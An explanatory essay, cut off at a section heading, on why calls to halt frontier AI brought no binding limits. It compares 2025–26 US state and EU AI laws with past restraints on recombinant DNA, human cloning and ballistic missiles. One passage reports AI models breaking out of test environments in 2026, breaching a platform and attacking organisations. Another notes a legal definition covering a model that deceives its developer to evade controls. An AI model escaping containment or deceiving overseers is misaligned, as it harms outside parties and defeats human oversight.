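# Why calls to halt frontier AI development produced no binding limits

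## What counts as a binding limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies build them. Researchers and campaigners have asked for a pause or slowdown in their development since March 2023, and the heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown in 2026. As of December 2026, no law or treaty caps how capable a model may be or how much computing power may be used to train it. People have also tried to restrain other technologies, including recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another), human cloning, ballistic missiles, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and changes to human DNA that children inherit. Those attempts are probably the best evidence on what makes a restraint hold.

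Here, a binding limit is a rule with legal force that forbids or caps the activity itself. Legal duties to report on the work, test a product or publish a safety plan do not count, even if they are enforced with fines, because a company can meet them and still build whatever it likes.

### Compute, pauses and pacing

A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, until the outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and can estimate the total from the chips used and how long they run. Compute is a crude measure of capability, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. But a developer knows roughly how much compute it will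 use before training begins, when it can't yet be certain what the model will be able to do.

That makes compute convenient for legal definitions. In California's statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. New York and Illinois use the same number. The European Commission ties its category, models with "systemic risk", to the most advanced models at any given time, and the compliance guide *EU AI Act* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth as many. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, so California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year and recommend changes.

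These numbers are compute thresholds, amounts above which a rule applies, not ceilings. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations in California takes on some new duties but can keep using more compute.

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to an activity, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A pause is a temporary moratorium. In AI, it usually means a halt to training models above a stated size or capability, as in the March 2023 open letter that asked for six months. Pacing, a term from 2026, means deliberately slowing AI progress without stopping it. Pacing looks harder to turn into a rule than a pause does. A company breaks a pause by training a model above the stated limit, but deciding whether it moved too fast requires an agreed speed to compare against.

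### Forms of restraint

Restraints on a technology come in several legal forms. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Whom it binds | What happens to a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody; signatories only lend their names | Embarrassment, at most |
| Voluntary pause | Those who join it, for as long as they choose | Criticism from peers |
| Funding condition | Anyone who takes the funder's money | Loss of the grant, and perhaps of later ones |
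| Export guideline | Governments that subscribe to it, which then apply it through their own licensing laws | Complaints from other governments; an exporter who ships without a licence can face prosecution at home |
| National statute | Everyone within the country's jurisdiction (or a state's, in a federal country) | Fines, loss of a licence, sometimes prison |
| Treaty | States that ratify it, and their citizens once domestic law follows | Protest or sanctions from other states, if they find out |
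| Treaty with inspection | The same states, which must also admit inspectors | The same penalties, with a much better chance of detection |

The order reflects legal force, which can differ from effect. A funding condition can stop nearly all the work in a field where one agency pays for most of it, but it does not restrict a company that spends its own money. A treaty can fail badly when nobody checks compliance. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

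A rule's legal form is also separate from its content. A statute ranks high in the table, but legislators can use one to ban an activity or merely to require an annual report on it. Most of the confusion about AI limits comes from confusing the two, because several governments now have frontier AI statutes with real penalties.

### The AI laws of December 2026

Three US states have passed such laws, and the later two borrow heavily from California's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that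 explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects a model's parameters from theft. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and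 the law protects employees who raise an alarm.

The duty to follow the framework comes nearest to a limit. If a company promises in its framework to withhold any model above some level of danger, breaking that promise violates California law. The state caps penalties at a modest $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. But the statute does not require any official to approve changes to the framework, so the company can weaken or remove the promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

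New York came closer to a real prohibition and then retreated. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). An earlier draft, published by the New York State Senate, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through crimes that a model commits with little human intervention. Even that draft exempted training from its definition of deployment, so a company could have built a dangerous model as long as it didn't deploy it.

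Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated a replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement repeals the earlier article and drops its deployment ban (New York State Senate, 2026). It also cuts the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. The new text closely follows California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

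Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is the first state law to mandate independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. The audits start in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, must be given access to unredacted documents, and writes a report that the developer publishes with redactions. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, not whether the model is too dangerous to build.

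The New York and Illinois statutes both contain a registration requirement worded as a prohibition. Under it, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike the abandoned New York clause, it covers development as well as release. But the statement need only give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and neither statute lets officials refuse a filing because of what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. Over a year, the daily penalty comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. A legislature could perhaps build a licensing system on this requirement, but none has.

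The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American laws. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, test and secure their models, and report serious incidents. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks as well, which regulates their conduct and not only their paperwork. But the Act sets no level of capability or compute at which mitigation requires a provider to stop.

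EU lawmakers can ban AI systems outright when they choose to. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). This is a binding limit on a kind of product, but it does not limit the general capabilities of models.

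### The power to take a model off the market

The best candidate for an existing binding limit on frontier AI is in *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission. It lists the measures that the Commission may request from a provider, the last of which is to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider fails to comply, ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has held these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

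The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the market under Article 93 could arguably become a cap. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk, but the article sets no separate trigger for market restriction beyond the general condition that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A bold Commission could announce that it would seek the withdrawal of any model with a specified ability, and developers would then face something close to a capability limit for the whole EU market.

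The rest of the Act makes that reading hard to support. The recital in Springlex (2024), an unofficial copy of the text, presents market restriction as one of several ways to enforce duties that providers already have, so its purpose is to punish or repair non-compliance. The European Commission calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where those are not enough. Before requesting a measure, it may open a further, structured dialogue, and if the provider offers adequate commitments, it can make them binding and close the case. More fundamentally, the power applies to the sale of a model in Europe. A company under such an order could sell the same model elsewhere, and Article 93 does not mention halting the training of its successor. The Commission can limit one product in one market, case by case, which is more power than any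 American state has but is not a cap on capability or compute.

How far the Act reaches inside a laboratory is now disputed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the breaches had affected anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

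Legal experts doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. If they are right, the Commission has no power over much of what happens before a model goes on sale. Bloomberg's sources, however, think the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The Act's wording gives this view some support, since the duty to assess systemic risks covers risks from a model's "development", in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. Even if the Act does apply, the likely outcome is a fine or an order to assess risks better, and the companies could go on training.

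California's law was already in force that summer, but it may not have required even a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company's servers could easily involve none of these.

### Questions for each case

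The same three questions apply to a missile agreement, a virus experiment and an AI model. The first is what people asked for and whom they asked, because a request to fellow scientists, who can simply agree, differs from a request to rival governments. The second is what anyone then adopted, and in which of the forms in the table, since campaigners often ask for one form and get another. The third is how long the restraint lasted and, if it ended, whether it expired on schedule, someone repealed it, or people just stopped observing it.

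Whether a rule exists and whether the activity stopped are separate questions. A rule can remain in place for decades while the work continues in another country or under another name. An activity can also stop because it was too hard, too expensive or useless, in which case the rule against it deserves little of the credit.

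## Recombinant DNA and human cloning from 1974

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Scientists did so for about seven months, then resumed work under safety rules, which the US government loosened once the danger seemed small. A generation later, many countries banned human cloning outright. Although no one has produced a confirmed human clone, the bans are probably weaker evidence than the 1974 pause that restraint works, because almost nobody able to clone a human being was trying to, while the researchers in 1974 were ready to do the experiments they put off.

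### Gene splicing and the feared harm

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two organisms with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts only at a particular sequence. One such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that pair with any other ends it has cut, so a frog gene will attach to bacterial DNA as readily as to frog DNA. A second enzyme seals the join. The biologist usually splices the foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the plasmid, including the new gene, as it divides. The sticky-end method made splicing much easier. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis worked it out in 1972.

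The worry was mostly about the bacterium laboratories used, *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Mertz had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught her on a summer course, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object that such a bacterium might carry a cancer-causing gene into people. Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule out the danger, and shelved the experiment.

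The limited evidence pointed the other way. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and several million people received it with no visible change in their cancer rates, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. But nobody had followed those people closely enough to be sure that their rates hadn't changed. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, when it wrote its rules for the field.

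In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics and got the hybrid to work inside *E. coli*. Scientists who heard the result at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. By then other laboratories were asking for plasmids, and some wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment Berg had dropped. Berg recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

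### The Berg letter

Berg's committee published its appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and joining DNA from tumour viruses or any other animal virus to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. The committee asked only for caution in splicing ordinary animal DNA into bacteria.

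The deferral proposed in the letter would end once scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories asked NIH to set up a committee to test the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

Some scientists were displeased. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished that the academy had been less pompous about it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes an interview in which Charles Weissmann of Zurich described one European scientist's suspicion that the Americans had set up a "closed shop", in which they would go on exploring their early results while everyone else stood still. Others complied, including Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who stopped plasmid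 experiments already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light. The claim is still fairly believable, because academic biologists get credit by publishing first and would have gained little from breaking the pause to get a result they had to hide.

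### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They disagreed widely. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without elaborate restrictions, and Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner made agreement easier by promoting the idea of breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, in addition to containing them with walls and air filters. This would let scientists work safely without first settling how dangerous the experiments were.

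On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the liability that scientists might face, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor could have the final say over their rules. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to finish the rules themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

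Berg, Baltimore and the other organisers wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) that containment should match the estimated risk, strictly at first and more loosely as knowledge improved. They also told scientists not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes, and not to grow more than ten litres of any culture able to make a harmful product.

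The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, so what had been a voluntary pause became a condition of funding. NIH (1976) released its full guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied from that day to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors.

The guidelines set a physical and a biological containment level for each type of experiment. The lowest physical level, P1, meant ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added a few precautions, such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets, and P3 required negative air pressure throughout the laboratory, so that air would leak in rather than out. P4, the level for the most dangerous known pathogens, required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. The lowest biological level, EK1, meant using K-12, the standard laboratory strain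 of *E. coli*, which seldom settles in the human bowel. EK2 required a weakened version, with about one bacterium in 100 million expected to survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to verify that the weakened strain was safe by feeding it to animals.

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. Congress considered bills to extend them to industry but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977, and some states also regulated the work, so the National Library of Medicine is wrong to report that no state or local proposal became law.

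Commercial interest soon put pressure on compliance with the rules. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They discovered the breach on 4 February but kept studying the clones for a time before destroying them. Yi quotes an observer who studied Boyer's laboratory in that period and wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

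Boyer's company, Genentech, found a legal way around the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, because natural DNA might carry unknown viral fragments. Genentech's collaborators built the gene chemically instead, which put the work outside the guidelines, and the company had bacteria making human insulin in 1978. This wasn't really a failure of the rules, because a chemically built gene contains no hidden virus and the rule had pushed a competitor towards the safer method.

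By then the case for strictness was weakening. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of the *E. coli* strain K-12 becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. Biologists also discovered that most animal genes are interrupted by sequences that bacteria cannot edit out, so a natural animal gene would rarely produce a working protein in *E. coli*. NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, after a long struggle that Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In January 1980 the agency lowered the physical containment required for many experiments with K-12, which was used in about 80% of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Europe's molecular biologists had built a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, which the relaxation soon made obsolete.

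A lighter version of the guidelines still exists. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that institutions that receive NIH money must follow it and that companies have done so voluntarily. The paper describes the original fears as greatly overstated.

### Why scientists kept the pause

Few laboratories could do the work, and they depended on one another. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, and Cohen had isolated the plasmid that many others wanted. Both men signed the letter, and either could have refused to supply someone who ignored it. Most researchers also worked in public institutions, and Berg later thought this had made it easier for them to get together and speak up, according to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*.

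NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, which is a common explanation for the success of 1974. This funding explains the guidelines better than it explains the pause, because NIH first set rules for its grantees the day after Asilomar. A biologist who broke the pause in November 1974 would not have violated any grant condition. But anyone who hoped for another NIH grant had good reason not to embarrass the field, and that may have been enough to sustain the pause.

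The terms of the pause probably mattered at least as much. Berg's committee asked scientists to defer only two kinds of experiment. Researchers knew a meeting would take up the question within months, and containment then let them resume while the risk was still uncertain. Waiting half a year was a small sacrifice. The insulin race suggests that these low stakes helped a great deal. By 1977 formal rules backed by funding were in force, and a leading laboratory still broke them when a rival might beat it.

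Critics at the time objected to who was making the decisions. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter calling for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but did not. David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. In *Spineless. Again*, Wain-Hobson quotes the historian Susan Wright, who sees these exclusions as essential to the plan. In her view, NIH had already decided to develop voluntary controls, and the conference was meant to support that decision.

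The agenda for the safety talks also excluded financial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, four months into a pause that both inventors had publicly requested. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the talks.

The critics seem right that biologists asked how to do the experiments safely, which they could answer, but left out whether to do them and who would profit. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers this habit of self-regulation, rather than any particular rule, to be Asilomar's real legacy. NIH added 14 members, including six non-biologists, to its advisory committee in December 1978, but by then the framework was more than two years old. The narrow agenda made the pause easier to end, but also easier to keep. A conference that also had to settle eugenics, weapons and patents would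 probably not have reached agreement in three and a half days.

### Cloning after Dolly

The cloning debate began with a sheep cloned by somatic cell nuclear transfer. In this technique, a scientist removes the chromosomes from an egg and replaces them with the nucleus of a somatic cell, an ordinary body cell such as a skin cell. An electric pulse can fuse the two and start the egg dividing. If the embryo develops, the scientist can transfer it to a surrogate mother. The animal she gives birth to will have almost exactly the same DNA as the one that supplied the body cell.

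Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland fused udder cells from an adult ewe with 277 eggs. Only 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer. The team placed them in 13 ewes, and one gave birth to Dolly in July 1996, a success rate of about 0.4% per egg. At that rate, and with a dozen eggs from each donation, a single human birth would take about 23 egg donations and about a dozen surrogates. Cloned animals that reached term were often abnormally large or died soon after birth.

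The Roslin Institute announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. On 4 March President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked privately funded scientists to hold off voluntarily. In January 1998, after the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would open a cloning clinic, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared that it already had jurisdiction over human cloning. It argued that a cloned embryo is a biological product, so anyone who wants to start a pregnancy with one needs its permission first. The agency said it would refuse permission while safety questions remained open. No court has tested the FDA's claim to jurisdiction, and because its argument is only about safety, it would weaken if cloning became safer.

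European governments chose prohibition from the start. In January 1998, the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol that forbids creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It took effect in March 2001 and binds the countries that ratify it, about two dozen so far. Britain never signed. It relied on its 1990 embryology law until 15 November 2001, when the High Court ruled that the law's definition of an embryo did not cover one made without fertilisation. Parliament closed the gap 19 days later with the Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001, which made it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to place such an embryo in a woman.

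Britain could move so fast partly because it had already decided to allow research cloning under licence, while the US Congress could not agree on whether to allow it. Research cloning uses the same technique as reproductive cloning, the making of a cloned baby, but scientists grow the embryo for only a few days and then take stem cells from it, which destroys it. In Washington nearly everyone wanted to outlaw reproductive cloning, but they split over research cloning. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds in 2001, by 265 votes to 162, and again in 2003, by 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither that ban nor a rival bill that would have outlawed only reproductive cloning. Opponents of embryo research thought the narrower bill was worse than no law, because it would have let scientists create cloned embryos and then in effect required their destruction. Patients' groups and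 many scientists likewise preferred no law to a ban that would have ended a line of medical research.

The same dispute prevented a treaty. France and Germany proposed a United Nations convention against reproductive cloning in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it cover research cloning as well. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Britain voted against it and said it would go on licensing research cloning.

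The United States still has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The FDA claims authority over human cloning, a clause in the yearly budget bars federal funding for creating embryos for research, and more than a dozen states ban reproductive cloning. Britain banned it in 2001 and kept the ban in a broader embryology law in 2008. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits it, and China's criminal code has punished implanting cloned human embryos since 2021. Dozens of other countries also ban reproductive cloning. These national bans are binding limits, and legislators passed many of them within a few years of the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

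### Whether the cloning bans worked

Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and never produced a DNA test. Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist in Kentucky, said in 2009 that he had transferred 11 cloned embryos to four women at a laboratory abroad and that no lasting pregnancy resulted. Many scientists doubted him, but if he was telling the truth, he moved the experiment abroad because of the law, and it failed for biological reasons.

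Only one case offers decent evidence that the law deterred anyone. In 2001 FDA investigators visited a laboratory that Clonaid had set up in West Virginia with money from a former state legislator who wanted to clone his dead baby son. The FDA's legal theory was debatable, but its intervention was enough to make him withdraw his support, and Clonaid's chief scientist agreed not to attempt human cloning in the United States. The laboratory probably could not have produced a baby anyway.

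Otherwise, the bans have forbidden something few people had reason to try. In any country, with or without a ban, a doctor who tried cloning a person in 2001 would have risked dead or damaged infants, lawsuits and the end of their career. Demand was also small, because most infertile couples can have a child by other means, such as donated eggs or sperm.

The effect of the laws could be separated from lack of interest if cloning became safer while the laws stayed the same. It has become somewhat safer. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method, with two healthy births from 79 embryos transferred to 21 surrogates. But those clones came from fetal cells. When the scientists used adult cells, as anyone copying a living person would have to, both of the babies born soon died. If the method became about as safe as ordinary IVF and cloned babies then appeared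 only in countries without bans, the difference could be attributed to the bans. If none appeared anywhere, lack of interest would be the better explanation. No cloned babies have been born in either group of countries so far, so comparing the two groups can't yet separate these explanations.

Records of refused applications, prosecutions, and clinics that dropped their plans or moved abroad because of the law would also help. Such records are easy to find for recombinant DNA, from Curtiss's abandoned plasmids to Genentech's synthetic gene, but there are few for human cloning besides the West Virginia case.

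The pet trade suggests, however, that there is some demand for human cloning. Companies sell cloned dogs and cats for tens of thousands of dollars, mostly to owners grieving for the original, even though the method still wastes many embryos. Some bereaved parents would presumably pay more to clone a child, so the bans may yet face a real test if the method becomes safe.

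## Ballistic-missile technology from 1987

Missiles are harder to restrain than human cloning. Almost nobody who could clone a human being wanted to, but many governments want missiles and can truthfully say that they also want rockets for launching satellites. In April 1987 seven rich countries agreed not to help others build large missiles, an arrangement called the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In December the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which they destroyed a whole class of their own missiles. The MTCR still exists and has probably delayed the spread of missiles, but it did not stop the governments that wanted them most. The INF Treaty was fully effective for more than a decade and ended in 2019.

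### Satellites and warheads

A ballistic missile burns its engines for at most the first few minutes of flight, then coasts along an arc to its target. A satellite launcher works the same way but goes fast enough to put its cargo in orbit. Both need powerful engines, light tanks and accurate guidance, and the larger ones need stages that separate cleanly. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an intercontinental missile, and India later built the first stage of its Agni missile from a satellite launcher. Graham and Mistry write in *Two Treaties to Contain Missile Proliferation* (2006) that turning a space rocket into a weapon mainly requires adding a re-entry vehicle, which protects the warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and a suitable targeting system.

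A government can therefore work towards a missile under the name of a space programme, and it may sincerely want both. Independence in space has value. In 2012 an Argentine official complained in an interview with Blinder that a French company was charging $80 million to launch a single communications satellite (Blinder, 2015, *Hacia una política espacial en la Argentina*).

One remedy is to launch other countries' satellites at a low price. The United States explored this with North Korea in 2000, offering two to four launches a year if the North gave up long-range rockets, but the talks stalled in 2001. The offer would at least have shown whether North Korea wanted satellites or missiles.

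### How the MTCR works

Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. It now has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995 and India, the newest member, in 2016. The MTCR describes itself as an informal political understanding that imposes no legal obligations. It first covered missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in 1992 the members extended it to delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It covers drones as well as rockets.

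The partners share a list of controlled goods, the Annex, which has two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones able to carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, their major subsystems, such as stages, engines and guidance sets, the related software and know-how, and the factories that make them. The founders chose 500 kg because a country's first, crude nuclear warhead would weigh about that much, and 300 km because that distance matters strategically in a compact region such as the Korean peninsula. Category II covers less sensitive parts and materials, many with civilian uses, and complete systems that can fly 300 km with a smaller load.

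A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for a licence. If the item is in Category I, the MTCR guidelines call for "a strong presumption to deny", whatever the purpose of the sale. The government may approve it only on "rare occasions", with binding assurances from the buyer's government, and must take responsibility for how the buyer uses it. It may never approve the export of a Category I factory. For Category II, officials decide case by case, but the presumption of denial also applies if they think the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Since 2003, partners must also be able to stop exports of unlisted goods intended for such weapons. When one government refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before approving a sale of the same item.

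Each government still makes its own decision, and no inspectors check on it. The regime has no secretariat, and France circulates the documents. It also has no penalties for members, although the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that US law requires Washington to impose sanctions over missile transfers. The regime's main punishment is therefore one that a powerful member chose to write into its own law. The guidelines also don't restrict the missiles that a member builds for itself.

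### Trading payload for range

The payload and range limits are connected, because a missile with a lighter load flies faster and so goes farther. For example, an imaginary single-stage missile, roughly the size of the Soviet Scud, weighs 1,100 kg when empty, holds 3,500 kg of propellant and expels its exhaust at 2,250 metres per second. Its seller advertises it with an 800 kg warhead. With that warhead, it weighs 5,400 kg at launch and 1,900 kg once the propellant has burned.

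The rocket equation gives the speed gained as the exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two masses, 2,250 × ln(5,400 / 1,900), or about 2,350 metres per second. Gravity and air resistance might take away 700 of that, leaving 1,650. For a short flight at the best angle, the range is roughly the square of the speed divided by the acceleration due to gravity, 1,650² / 9.81, or about 280 km, so the missile as advertised falls short of Category I.

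Now the buyer takes 300 kg out of the warhead. The two masses become 5,100 kg and 1,600 kg, the final speed rises to about 1,910 metres per second, and the range grows to about 370 km. The missile can carry 500 kg well beyond 300 km, so it belonged in Category I even before the change. The Annex requires governments to allow for this trade-off between payload and range when they assess an export. Iraq had already shown the need for this in the 1980s, when its engineers reduced the warheads of their Scuds and lengthened the fuel tanks, which roughly doubled the 300 km range and put Tehran within reach.

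### Condor II

The regime's best-known success is the end of Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. After Argentina lost the 1982 war over the Falkland Islands to Britain, its air force wanted a weapon that could reach them from the mainland. It planned a missile that could carry 500 kg over 1,000 km, well inside Category I. Iraq agreed to provide just over three-quarters of the money, more than $3 billion. More than 150 engineers and 20 companies from western Europe supplied expertise, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group in Washington.

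The United States first targeted the supply network. It pressed European companies to withdraw, and the new guidelines gave their governments a reason to help. In 1988 American prosecutors charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist, with conspiring to export missile materials, and he later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of carbon fabric for rocket nozzles. Egypt's president dismissed the defence minister over the smuggling, and Egypt left the project in 1989. Iraq, short of money after its war with Iran, stopped paying the same year.

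The United States then pressured Argentina directly. When President Carlos Menem visited in September 1989, American officials warned that Argentina risked losing US credits and funding unless it stopped work on Condor II. Inflation that year reached 40% a month, and the country was $2.2 billion behind on its foreign debt payments. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimated that finishing the missile without Argentina's partners would have cost at least $6.6 billion. Menem cancelled the contract with the Swiss firm that managed the project in August 1990, and had officially ended the programme by that November, according to a CIA report summarised by the Federation of American Scientists.

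The United States also offered rewards. It would sponsor Argentina for membership of the MTCR if Argentina handed over its sensitive Condor II material, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. In February 1993 the United States signed a memorandum authorising sales of advanced computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems. Argentina sent missile parts to Spain, and from there to the United States for destruction, and joined the MTCR that year.

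It is hard to say how much of this the MTCR achieved. The missile had serious guidance problems and never made a real test flight, the project had lost its main funder, and Argentina was making peace with its rival Brazil. Menem also had a wider policy of avoiding quarrels with the United States unless Argentines' material welfare was at stake. Blinder, who studies that policy, treats the cancellation of Condor II as part of it. American credit probably mattered more than the MTCR, but the regime made it harder for Argentina to replace a supplier that Washington had deterred.

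Some interest in rockets remained in Argentina. Around 2010 an institute of the defence ministry launched two small rockets that used a fuel similar to Condor II's. The institute's head told Blinder that the rockets had both civilian and military uses, and that the foreign ministry, which was supposed to control space policy, had not known about them.

### North Korea, Iran and Pakistan

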